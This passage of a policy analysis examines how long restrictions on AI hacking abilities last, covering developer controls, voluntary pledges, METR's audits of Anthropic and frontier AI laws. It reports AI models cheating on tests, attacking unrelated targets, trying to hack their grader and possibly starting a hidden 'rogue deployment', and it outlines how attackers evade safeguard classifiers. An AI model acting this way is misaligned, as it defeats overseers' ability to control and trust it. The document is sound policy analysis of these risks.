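| AISI | Hacking (GLM-5.2) | 4 to 7 months |
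| Lyptus Research | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| Barry | Hacking (GLM-5.3) | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Hacking (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | About 5 months |

For hacking, then, four to seven months is a fair starting point. AISI's figure fell in the first half of 2026, but that is weak evidence that the lag will keep shrinking, because extrapolation has a poor record here. In June 2026 Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend on one Artificial Analysis index and found that the gap would close on 3 December 2026. Raschka's figure for that date is still 93 days, though on a different index from the same firm. Dborin didn't trust the trend line either, and when he repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag had stayed flat at just under five months. AISI likewise concluded from its Kimi K3.1 Pro results that the gap had broadly held since July. Even with a steady lag, the hacking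 ability that anyone can download keeps rising, a few months behind the best models.

### Why the lag in use may be longer or shorter

Developers can train a model to do well on public tests without making it equally good at anything else. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on LessWrong, puts open-weight models four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Epoch AI says its own estimate of four months may be too short for the same reason. A model can also cheat during a test, as GLM-5.3 did to reach correct answers when the security firm Irregular tested it (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). However, GLM-5.3 also succeeded at multistage attacks in a separate evaluation.

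Good test scores do not guarantee that a model will be useful in practice. SemiAnalysis notes that DeepSeek R1 scored well in early 2025 but saw little valuable use, unlike GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 in 2026. In July, AISI's ranges for testing hacking had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model that did well there might be caught early in a real company's network.

Developers also have models that nobody outside has tested. Raschka and Epoch AI compare only released models, and a laboratory may have reached a given score months before its public model did. For the hacking rule, the period should be measured from when the restricted group first gets access, because defenders cannot use a model that is still inside the laboratory.

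Benchmark lags also overstate how long a restriction lasts because testers usually limit how many *tokens* (short chunks of text) a model may process, and an attacker can pay for more. Lyptus Research measured the length of task a model can handle, based on how long the task takes a human. When it let GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens instead of two million, that length rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. The best models' task length has been doubling every 5.7 months, so this 3.4-fold increase is equivalent to about ten months of progress. If open-weight models benefit as much from extra tokens, which Lyptus's result for a hosted model doesn't establish, an attacker willing to spend five times as much could more than make up for the whole lag. Defenders with the better model can spend more too, but an attacker may only need to overcome a fixed level of defence, such as that of one company.

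Many tasks do not need the best model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task they can complete, but that either kind can handle tasks under eight hours. Substitutes for those tasks are therefore already available. Good tools can also make up for some of a weaker model's missing ability. The security firm Aisle said in June that its own system was outperforming Mythos in several tests.

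### What happens as the cost falls

An ability can be available but too expensive for most people who would misuse it, though that protection does not last long. The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023 (Roodman 2026, *The plunging price of thought*). That compounds to the thirteenfold yearly fall that Epoch AI reports. For example, in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 needed about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did it for about 0.04 cents (Roodman and Bye 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*).

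The five benchmarks behind this figure cover mathematics, hard sciences and games such as chess, so applying it to hacking is a guess. If it does apply, an attack that costs $1,000 in computing today will cost about $77 in a year. The cost of a hacking test already varies widely by model. At list prices, a 100-million-token run on AISI's range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

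V4-Pro was clearly weaker on that range, but somebody could run it 71 times for the price of one Opus run. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of the 71 would succeed is about 97%. That calculation doesn't hold if the model lacks a necessary skill, because every attempt would then fail at the same step, or if early failures alert the victim.

Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open-weight models are less of a threat than they appear because hosted frontier models are also getting cheaper at any given level of capability. This is a good argument about ordinary customers, who may see no reason to leave, but it doesn't apply to attackers, who cannot buy the hosted ability at any price if the restriction works.

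Hardware adds another delay. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary home computer. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. Anyone estimating a restriction's duration should therefore specify whether it is meant to stop a criminal group that can rent servers or a teenager with a gaming PC, because the teenager may have to wait several months longer.

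### Two calculations about suppliers

Suppose that *n* suppliers can provide a restricted capability, that each keeps the restriction for a year with probability *p*, and that their decisions are independent. The probability that all of them keep it is p^n. Even if each supplier is quite reliable, with a *p* of 0.9, the restriction has a 53% chance of lasting the year with six suppliers and a 12% chance with twenty.

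Under the same assumptions, if the risk is spread evenly over the year, the chance that all six suppliers are still keeping to the restriction falls to one half after about 13 months. With twenty suppliers, this takes about four months. Adding a supplier shortens the life of a restriction even if the newcomer is as careful as everyone else. Interconnects counts only four substantial sellers of hosted models but many more open-weight developers, so the number of suppliers, *n*, depends heavily on whether the open-weight developers have the ability yet.

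The assumption of independence is the weakest part. If we don't know how the suppliers' decisions are related, the true probability for six suppliers could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9. It is 0.9 if they all drop the limit together or not at all, and 0.4 if no two ever drop it in the same year. A common cause raises the probability. For instance, one government could order every developer in its territory to keep the limit, and Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek are all Chinese.

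Rivalry can lower *p*, because one company's restraint gives another a reason to do the opposite. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, write that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Anthropic's restrictions on access to Mythos and argued that small security teams and open-source programmers should have such tools too. The first failure also lowers *p*, because once one supplier has published its weights, the others have less to gain by holding back.

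The other calculation, about demand, estimates how much total use falls when a supplier withdraws. Suppose the supplier has 40% of all use and 90% of its users switch to another supplier. Total use falls by 4%, because only the 10% of its users who do not switch are lost, and 10% of 40% is 4%. This assumes that those who switch use the new model as much as the old one and that the other suppliers have the capacity to serve them.

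It also assumes that the substitute works as well. If the substitute succeeds half as often, the withdrawn supplier's former users keep only 45% of their earlier successes (0.9 × 0.5). Total use still falls by only 4%, so counting users alone would make the withdrawal look nearly useless. A switching rate taken from ordinary customers can also mislead. *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026) reports that companies said they were moving routine work to open-weight models because these could cost up to 50 times less. Attackers have a different reason to switch, since nobody can then close their account, and they may do so at a higher rate than any business would.

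### What a delay of a few months is worth

A temporary restriction can be worth having if defenders use the time, though not everyone agrees. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that it was no longer possible to limit powerful hacking abilities to benign users, and interpreted a joint warning from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies as reflecting the same belief. His argument is strongest against a restriction meant to be permanent.

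Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made the general argument in a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*. Once a frontier model has an ability, the cost of reproducing it falls and more and more people can get it. Stopping them all would require increasingly intrusive control over computing and research. But the first model serves as a warning, and it takes some time before anyone can get the same ability. Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer" and wants society to use it to prepare for the ability becoming common. For hacking, that means repairing software and improving defences before attackers have equally good tools. AISI similarly treats the gap it measured as time for defenders to prepare.

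The argument depends on what defenders do before substitutes arrive. Early access to Mythos Preview let trusted defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues, and the count has grown a great deal since. But finding a flaw protects users only once they install the repair. If the lag is 20 weeks, a defender finds a flaw in week 4, and most users have the repair by week 12, those users are safe eight weeks before the substitute arrives. A hospital that does not install the repair until week 30 is exposed for ten weeks, so the restriction has only delayed its exposure.

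A published fix can even help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Mozilla publishes some Firefox fixes before it ships them to users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 such fixes for six Firefox releases, and it produced working attacks for all six for about $1,000 each. Loading a malicious web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer. Closing the gap between publishing and shipping fixes is a good use of the time a restriction provides, and it needs no new law.

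Friction also protects people, because even a small obstacle will deter someone who has an easier option. Sanabria (2026), a security practitioner, observes in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that most attackers want easy money and avoid unnecessary work. In September he had not yet seen a rise in attacks through previously unknown flaws, since years-old flaws still worked well enough. This supports a restriction, because casual criminals probably won't spend a weekend setting up an open-weight model to do what they can do already, but it also weakens the case, because they weren't going to use the strongest abilities of Mythos anyway. Friction also slows defenders, perhaps more than attackers. The Next Web reports the argument that attackers can adapt to a new model in a week and a hospital cannot.

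The very best model may also have no equal for a while. Interconnects describes open-weight models as in "a state of perpetual catch-up", because the best hosted models keep making new tasks possible. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, but neither completed AISI's hardest range, and Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model. A developer that always restricts its newest model could therefore give defenders a permanent lead of some months, even though each restriction expires. To do this, it would have to stay ahead of other developers and be willing to lose the sales.

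People still disagree about how much harm the delay prevents. Early in October, Nathan Lambert wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had become open-weight by accident in April. He argued that GLM-5.3 had by then been available for over a month, with little public evidence that much had changed. A wave of disclosures of critical flaws followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word.

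The October disclosures are inconclusive. Defenders disclose flaws when they find them, so a surge may mean the preparation is working. Lambert also points out that an attacker with a working Firefox exploit still has to get victims to visit the malicious page. Estimating how much damage the months of delay prevented would require a count of successful attacks before and after GLM-5.3's weights came out, and even then other causes would be hard to rule out.

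### Writing an estimate that others can check

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Axios compared this estimate with the release of Kimi K3 ten weeks later. The two are hard to compare, because Amodei named no test in the statement Axios reports, and Kimi K3's lag of 95 days is for general ability. In June Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months. But a restriction on hacking abilities fails as soon as one unrestricted model matches the restricted one, and Anthropic itself reported the first such model within about four months.

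To make an estimate checkable, a forecaster has to name the ability, the test, who runs it and how close a score counts as equal. The forecaster also has to state how many attempts and tokens the testers allow, how much a run may cost, and what marks the start and end of the period. For example, counting back "six to seven months" for GLM-5.3 gives about February if one starts from the release of its weights in August, but about April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, if one starts from October, when Epoch AI published the figure. The forecaster should also say which ways of ending the restriction the estimate covers, since a theft could end it on any day.

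For a model that its developer restricts on 1 January 2027, such an estimate might give a 70% chance that by 1 July anyone can download a model that completes as many steps on the same unpublished cyber range as the restricted model does. AISI would run the test ten times, allowing each run 100 million tokens and at most $100. The absence of such a model on 1 July would not prove the forecaster wrong, because a 70% forecast should fail three times in ten. The forecaster would need to make the same kind of estimate for each new restricted model, and publish every result, before a legislature could sensibly plan around the number.

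## What a developer can restrict by itself

If a hacking ability stays scarce for only four to seven months, a restriction has to begin on the day the ability appears. Usually only the developer can act that quickly, because it needs no new law and nobody else has a copy of the model until the developer shares it.

### How the controls on a hosted model work

When a customer asks a hosted model to find a flaw in a web server and write a program that exploits it, the request must pass several controls before the customer gets an answer. The customer may not notice any of them.

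The *usage policy* is the part of the contract that forbids certain uses, such as attacking systems without their owners' permission. It can't block anything by itself, but it gives the developer grounds to close an account. Account checks determine who gets an account. An email address and a payment card may be enough for ordinary use, while a more permissive version of the model might require proof of identity, an employer and evidence of defensive work.

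*Safeguard classifiers* do much of the blocking. These are models, usually small, that the developer trains to recognise one kind of request or answer. One classifier scores the customer's request, and another may score the answer as the main model produces it. If a score passes a threshold, the software stops the answer or sends the conversation to a human reviewer. The developer also trains the main model to refuse, so an attacker has to get past both the model and the classifiers.

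Setting the threshold for a classifier that blocks malicious requests is hard because attackers are rare. Suppose a developer receives a million requests about security flaws in a week, 1,000 of them from attackers. A classifier that catches 95% of the attackers' requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others will stop 950 malicious requests and 9,990 legitimate ones, so about 91% of its blocks are mistakes. If the developer relaxes the threshold so that the classifier wrongly blocks only 0.1% of legitimate requests but catches 70% of malicious ones, the wrong blocks drop to 999, but 300 malicious requests get through instead of 50.

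Account checks ease this trade-off. If only one in 100,000 requests from vetted users is malicious, the developer can switch off most of the blocking for them at little risk. Anthropic and OpenAI base their tiers on this reasoning. Blocking hindered legitimate work in July, when hosted models refused to analyse attack logs for Hugging Face's staff.

Attackers can reword a request, or split an attack into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts. The developer can ban some of these attackers afterwards, but they can open new accounts, so it has to link accounts through shared payment details, devices or habits.

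A developer can also limit who gets a model. Under *staged access*, it gives a new model to a small group first and widens the group as it learns what people do with it. It can also withhold the model entirely, as OpenAI did in February 2019 with the largest version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of misuse. OpenAI published that version nine months later. Most leading developers now have a published *safety framework*, which, unlike a usage policy, restricts the company's own decisions rather than its customers. The framework names the abilities the company would consider dangerous and the safeguards it would want before going further.

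### What only the developer can see and change

No other institution can match a developer's speed and knowledge. A developer can monitor requests as they arrive, within the limits of its privacy promises. An employee who notices twenty new accounts asking for pieces of the same attack can close them that afternoon, and the company may have a new filter running for every user by evening. If the fault is in the model, the developer can retrain it. Congress can do none of this, and *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) points out that it can take several years to act.

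Controls on customers don't help if the model misbehaves inside the company. There was no customer account to close when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says the models attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader evaluating them. The developer also has to restrict its own tests and training, and it can act quickly there too. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety after the recent incidents.

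A company may know about a danger and still not act on it. On 29 September the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The employees who first see a problem may have no power to stop a release, and the executives who can stop it also have to answer for the lost revenue.

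### Staged access in practice: Mythos

The most ambitious use of staged access so far is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. Anthropic expanded the project in June and later admitted more security teams through its verification program.

Anthropic's choice did not bind anyone else, and abilities at the level of Mythos Preview stayed scarce for only about twenty weeks, until Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3.

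Defenders used the head start to find 129,000 vulnerabilities. If Anthropic had put the model on general sale in April, they would have found fewer, or had to compete with attackers to find them. Nobody knows how many of those flaws attackers would have found first.

A private company also had to decide who counted as a defender. A large bank or software maker is easy to identify and vet. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may have no employer to vouch for him, even though a flaw in his code can expose millions of people. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3, it made this argument against Anthropic. The argument has some force, though it also suited Z.ai's commercial interests.

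Giving more defenders access makes it more likely that an attacker will get in too. If each approved organisation has a 1% chance per year that an attacker gets into its account, and these chances are independent, the probability of at least one such break-in is about 39% with 50 organisations and over 99% with 500. A break-in of this kind is less serious than theft of the model's weights, because the intruder can use the hosted model only until somebody notices, while a thief could keep using stolen weights indefinitely. Still, with hundreds of approved organisations, a developer has to assume that attackers control some accounts and keep monitoring all of them.

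### How well companies keep their promises

A published promise works only as long as the company chooses to keep it. In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting their weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on these commitments, using what the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

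The study could score only public evidence, so the eleven companies with zeros may have guarded their weights but not wanted to describe how. But a customer or regulator cannot rely on protection that nobody outside the company can confirm, so a low score is still a reason to doubt the commitment.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the twelve frameworks that followed against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52%. Most companies had not quantified the risk they would tolerate or specified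 which model abilities would make them pause.

Wang and Huang's scores measure whether companies acted on a promise, while Stelling's measure the quality of the promise. A developer can follow a vague framework perfectly and still restrict very little.

Companies also rewrite their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and would still keep stronger safeguards than the rival's.

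Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop building models if their capabilities outstripped its ability to control them, according to Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute in the institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*. When Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, Jared Kaplan told *Time* that stopping training while competitors went ahead would not help anyone.

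This is hard to fault as a description of one company's position. If Anthropic had stopped alone, it would have lost customers and influence, and somebody else would have built the same abilities a few months later. But if every framework has such a clause, the least careful company can lower the standard for all of them. A framework is therefore much less durable than a statute. A board can change it in an afternoon, and is most likely to want to when competition is fierce.

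### Checking by consent

Outsiders can check whether a developer keeps its promises only if the developer gives them access. METR, a nonprofit, evaluates frontier models with this kind of access. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without any human knowing.

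An outside reviewer can still criticise a company that consented to the review. In May, METR (2026) published its assessment of Anthropic's case that the risks from automated research were low, and found that the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to its sample size, its framing and the lack of detail in its questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists further material that Anthropic let it see, including the survey questions and an internal review of the report.

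The most thorough check ran from 12 August to 29 October, when METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time employees inside Anthropic. They interviewed staff about fifteen times and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free during the work. It saw test scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

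METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, although it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current speedup.

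Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions about risk and indicate where they depended on redacted material, but it wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

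Even so, outsiders learned something they could not have learned from Anthropic alone. In August the company had told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, though less than twice as fast. In the unpublished version that METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a twofold speedup and said the true figure could plausibly be above two. Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was defensible, but it sounded more reassuring than the unpublished one.

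METR had no power to enforce its findings. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a personal comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). In her view, Anthropic had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. If Anthropic disagrees, its interpretation of the policy prevails.

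Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too small, too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to decline the audit. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defines independence mainly in terms of money, saying that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

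The critical review in May is some evidence that friendship has not made METR lenient. The point about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. Anthropic could also decline individual requests for data during the assessment. It may have had good reasons each time, but a developer that wanted to manipulate a review would use the same power.

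Cotra thinks it is too early to talk about auditing because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. A company may report good scores on alignment tests only because training taught the model to do well on them. An auditor could confirm those scores without learning much about the danger, so Cotra wants companies to publish the evidence itself. Mowshowitz would have Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report, and a company cannot refuse a valid subpoena the way it can refuse a request from a nonprofit.

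The hacking rule would be easier to audit than the speed of research. An evaluator could report how many applicants a developer turned away, how many approved accounts it later closed and what share of simulated attacks its classifiers missed. A rival laboratory would learn little from these figures, so the developer would have a weaker excuse for redacting them.

### Why competitors struggle to hold back together

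A company gives up less by restraining itself if its rivals do the same. In September 2026 Amodei proposed a plan for "pacing the frontier", meaning giving companies enough time to make each model safe without halting progress. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Anthropic committed to this step alone. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, their governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to work on alignment.

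An example shows why the second step is difficult. Suppose two companies each earn 10 if both slow down and 7 if both race. If only one slows down, it earns 4 and the other earns 12. Whatever its rival does, each company earns more by racing (12 instead of 10, or 7 instead of 4), so both race and earn 7, although both would prefer 10. They could both slow down and earn 10 if each could verify what the other was doing and respond, which is why Amodei puts evaluators first.

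Companies might also slow down if caution benefited them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes such a "race to the top", in which good practice attracts employees and customers. In the example, slowing down would be the better choice whatever the rival did if it earned a bonus of more than 3. Nobody has measured the real bonus. Anthropic dropped a safety pledge in February, which suggests that the bonus is too small to make a company stop altogether.

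Some critics distrust the proposal because of who made it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to go public. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader most. Karpf therefore objects to letting the industry police itself.

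Antitrust law is another obstacle. Two carmakers may each decide independently to delay a new engine, but an agreement between them to do so could be an illegal restraint of trade, even if their motive is good. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defense that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. A company that loses such a case to private plaintiffs can owe three times the damage it caused.

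On 18 September 2026, within a week of Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Elon Musk's Grok models. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman and Musk had both responded favourably to the essay. The suit may well fail, because companies can favour the same policy without agreeing to anything. But a company's lawyers will still worry about what its executives say to competitors.

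Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, but Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about this in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The danger of an exemption is that companies that meet to discuss safety can also discuss prices or ways to keep out newcomers. Guidance gives companies only partial protection, because a subscriber can still sue even if a regulator has said it will not.

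How much legal protection competitors need depends on what they agree to. Warning each other about a new method of attack, or adopting the same hacking test, is fairly easy to defend because it leaves each company free to compete. A joint limit on the speed of development is much harder to defend. A common list of approved defenders would fall in between, since a security firm that one company rejected could not buy from any of them.

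### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The accord mostly concerns how each company supervises itself, so it raises fewer antitrust problems than a joint slowdown would.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers of control that the six companies accepted. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from hacking and biological weapons. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator should check it independently. Finally, an independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company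 fixes any problems.

The accord created no new regulatory requirements and no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a 17–20 September poll in which 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

In December the companies set themselves deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to convene the board committee. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

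In January, anyone will be able to tell whether a company has hired an auditor, but the audit may not mean much because the auditor assesses controls that the company designed. A developer that lets every customer use its models' strongest hacking abilities could pass if its monitoring worked as intended. Some important suppliers also did not sign the accord, including Amazon, whose Ergo is the best American open-weight model, and Z.ai and Moonshot, whose models ended the scarcity that Project Glasswing depended on.

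### From company practice to law

Self-restriction may matter most as a trial run for rules that later bind everyone. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, as several were doing voluntarily before the law passed. Legislators could see that these frameworks were workable, and the companies had less reason to oppose a duty they had already accepted.

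Amodei writes that responsible practices can spread between AI companies before any law requires them. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks the recruit to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". Amodei is an interested party, but the mechanism is plausible in an industry with few qualified researchers.

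Embedded evaluators quickly went from one developer's commitment to a proposal for legislation. Anthropic committed to them in September, the accord called for external auditors or evaluators later that month, and in November Amodei included them among five principles for legislation. The other four are risk assessments, testing and auditing, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. Anthropic was not solely responsible for the accord, since the summer's hacking incidents had put every signatory under pressure.

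OpenAI has also asked for binding rules. On 9 September it called on Congress to require common testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, incident reporting and monitoring for misalignment. Developers would have to give prompt written notice when a model bypassed security controls, and pass alignment evaluations before deployment. At the same time, OpenAI backed four California bills, two of which Governor Newsom had signed the day before. OpenAI calls this strategy "reverse federalism", in which states build a national baseline that Congress can later adopt (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

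A company that asks for a law may simply want its competitors to bear the same costs. That isn't necessarily a bad reason, because a careful developer that pays for testing loses business to a careless one that doesn't. But Stanciuc warns that a company asking to be regulated usually wants a particular kind of regulation. OpenAI can easily afford outside assessors and compliance staff, but a start-up may not be able to. The list would also do little for the hacking rule, because it includes tests and reports but nothing that would clearly oblige a competitor to reserve its strongest hacking abilities for vetted defenders.

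Voluntary measures can prepare for a law, but they can also delay one. After the accord, Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. Basu describes Sacks as treating the work as finished. A legislator who shares that view has little reason to hurry, and by early December Congress had enacted none of the major frontier AI bills before it.

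## What a statute can require

Amazon never signed the White House accord, and the companies that did sign face no penalty if they break it. A statute, by contrast, binds every supplier it covers, and courts can punish those that disobey. Under a statutory version of the hacking rule, no company could sell the strongest hacking abilities to an unvetted customer, so Anthropic would not lose business to a competitor that vetted nobody.

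Fines can also change the outcome of a race. In the earlier example of two competing companies, each earned more by racing (12 instead of 10 if its rival slowed down, 7 instead of 4 if its rival raced). If every company that races is fined just over 3, slowing down becomes the better choice whatever the rival does, because racing would then earn a little under 9 in the first case and a little under 4 in the second. If the regulator catches only half of the offenders, the fine has to exceed 6.

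Legislatures can also let victims sue and raise money for enforcement. Illinois will charge large frontier developers fees to pay for running its new law. A statute remains in force after a change of governor or chief executive, though a legislature can make it nearly useless by cutting the budget of the office that enforces it.

### The laws already passed

Four laws deal specifically with developers of the most capable models. The three American ones closely resemble one another, as the comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) shows.

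| Law | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Documentation and a copyright policy; for models with systemic risk, also testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | European Commission | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
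| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same, but incidents within 72 hours; register every two years | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same, with incidents within 72 hours; register every year; yearly independent audit | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |

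The European rules come with a *code of practice*, published in July 2025, which turns the Act's general duties into detailed steps. A company can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, but signing is voluntary, and a company that refuses, as Meta did, has to show compliance in some other way. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and require a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing parts of the Act, mainly the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, but the proposal kept the August date for general-purpose models.

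The American laws rely on disclosure. California chose this approach after a stricter bill, SB 1047, failed. That bill would have imposed risk assessments and new oversight on developers, according to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article. Developers would also have needed a way to shut their models down, and after serious harm the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting and applied strict standards to even basic functions.

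Newsom then turned to a group of experts, who wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that state bills after SB 1047 shifted from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over that bill. SB 53 still covers only the largest models, so Newsom's first objection applies to it too. But publishing a safety framework costs far less than facing a claim for damages, so a poorly chosen threshold does less harm.

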